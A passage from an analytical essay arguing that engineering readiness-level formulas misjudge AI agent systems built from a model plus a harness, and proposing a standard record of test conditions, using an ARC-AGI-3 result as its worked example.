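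The difference is easier to see with test scores in place of TRLs. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness, which can stand in here for the model's own ability. The Provider Adapter cannot play the games without a model, so its own score would be zero. With a perfect link, the formula gives

(0.627 + 0) / 2 = 0.31

The real combination scored 98.6%, but no link rating could bring the calculated result above 0.627, and taking the minimum of the two parts would give zero. Both methods assume that a system can be no better than its best part, whereas a harness is valuable because it and the model can together do things that neither could do alone.

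This calculation rates capability with a formula designed for TRLs, which measure maturity. A ceiling makes more sense for maturity. If a combination has worked for years in real operations, each of its parts has too, at least in that role, so it would be odd to call a system more proven than its most proven part.

Maturity and capability can also move in opposite directions. If a company finished a harness as effective as Agno's and put it into a product a week later, the product might be far more capable than the previous version but would have almost no record of dependable use. Lavin and Renard's rule would give the product the low level of the new harness. That level would be a sensible warning to a bank, but a forecaster could learn nothing from it about the gain in capability.

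The engineering analogy works better for deployed systems that do worse than their models' scores suggest. When agents lose information as they hand work to one another, or users misunderstand a correct answer, ratings of the parts overstate how well the whole system works, which is the problem the Stevens group set out to solve.

### Models trained for a harness

The SRL formula takes TRLs and IRLs as separate inputs. An assessor can rate a radio by itself and then rate its link to an autopilot. The two ratings are harder to separate for a language model, because developers often train it for a particular way of working. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes that reasoning changes how well the model itself appears to perform. On CORE-Bench, switching to Claude Code greatly improved Opus 4.5's score but not Opus 4.1's.

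Any rating of such a model already includes the effect of the harness used in the test. If an assessor gave the link between model and harness a low IRL because the two worked badly together, the formula would count the same weakness twice. Burnell and colleagues raise the possibility that the parts can't be separated at all, in which case the assessor would have no independent TRLs and IRLs to put into the formula. Testing several complete combinations avoids the problem but requires more tests.

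### How long a rating would last

A developer can replace a harness in weeks. OpenAI published its results with retained reasoning and compaction in July 2026, and by September ARC Prize was testing Astra in a harness with both features. Each such change would make a rating of the whole system out of date, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

At the 2024 workshop, Pinelis asked Brian Sauser what happens to an IRL when engineers constantly update a system already in use. Sauser replied that the measurement has to be as dynamic as the environment. That is difficult when, as Fisher reported, the government, the integrator and the vendors can take weeks just to agree on standards.

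A rating can also become outdated when the harness stays the same. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI system can become "un-ready" after deployment, because its developers retrain the model or its performance drifts. Vasquez and colleagues therefore reserve their top level for systems whose operators monitor performance and have a process for retraining or feedback. On their scale, if a company reworks part of a deployed system, the whole system drops to the level of that part.

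Frequent retesting can be expensive. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort levels in two harnesses, and the twelve published costs add up to about $359,000. Few developers would spend that much after every update. They could rerun only the tests for the links they had changed, but they would still need to test the whole system occasionally because models and harnesses depend on each other.

### A record instead of a level

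A short record of the test conditions and results would keep the useful parts of the engineering method without its arithmetic. It should include the model version, harness, tools, reasoning effort, score, cost, reliability over repeated runs and active safeguards. The table shows this record for Astra's best result on ARC-AGI-3, based on ARC Prize's September 2026 report. Empty cells mark details missing from the report.

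| Item | Published information |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra |
| Exact version or snapshot | |
| Harness | Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations |
| Tools | No code tools mentioned; the code sandbox was part of a separate test |
| Reasoning effort | High |
| Tasks | Semi-private games |
| Score | 99.9% |
| Cost | $18,817 |
| Reliability over repeated runs | |
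| Active safeguards | |
| Same model and effort in the Standard harness | 54.8%, at a cost of $40,705 |

The last row is an addition to the basic list. It lets a reader see how much of the score depends on the harness.

ARC Prize has published its testing code and plans to label every leaderboard result as Standard or Provider Adapter, but it does not give the model version. A company can update a model and keep its name, so a later tester who got a different score would not know whether the model had changed.

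The missing figure for reliability is more serious. ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run, so it may have had no figure to report. Astra scored almost as high at the other five effort levels in the same harness, which suggests the result was not a fluke. But a different effort level is a different configuration, and Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated attempts at the same task can have "wildly different results", especially on tasks with several steps. The safeguards probably made little difference to puzzle games, but on a cybersecurity test, leaving the safeguards cell empty could make the score useless to a customer.

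No widely used standard for reporting agent evaluations seems to require all of these items, though existing documents cover some. Developers' model cards describe the model, and a score listed there can easily become separated from information about the harness that produced it. The machine learning framework that grew out of Lavin and Renard's work has standardised "TRL Cards", which support its staged reviews of a technology's maturity. These cards track a project's progress towards deployment, while the record above describes a single test result. A provider that follows the EU's voluntary code of practice should already know much of what belongs in the record, because the code covers the harness and tools used in tests.

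ARC Prize's labels come closest to what is needed for reporting the harness, effort and cost. Research studies offer better examples for reliability. Li and colleagues, for instance, reported both the average success rate and the share of tasks completed in all 20 attempts. A developer that cannot afford to run a whole benchmark 20 times could repeat a random sample of the tasks and state the sample size.
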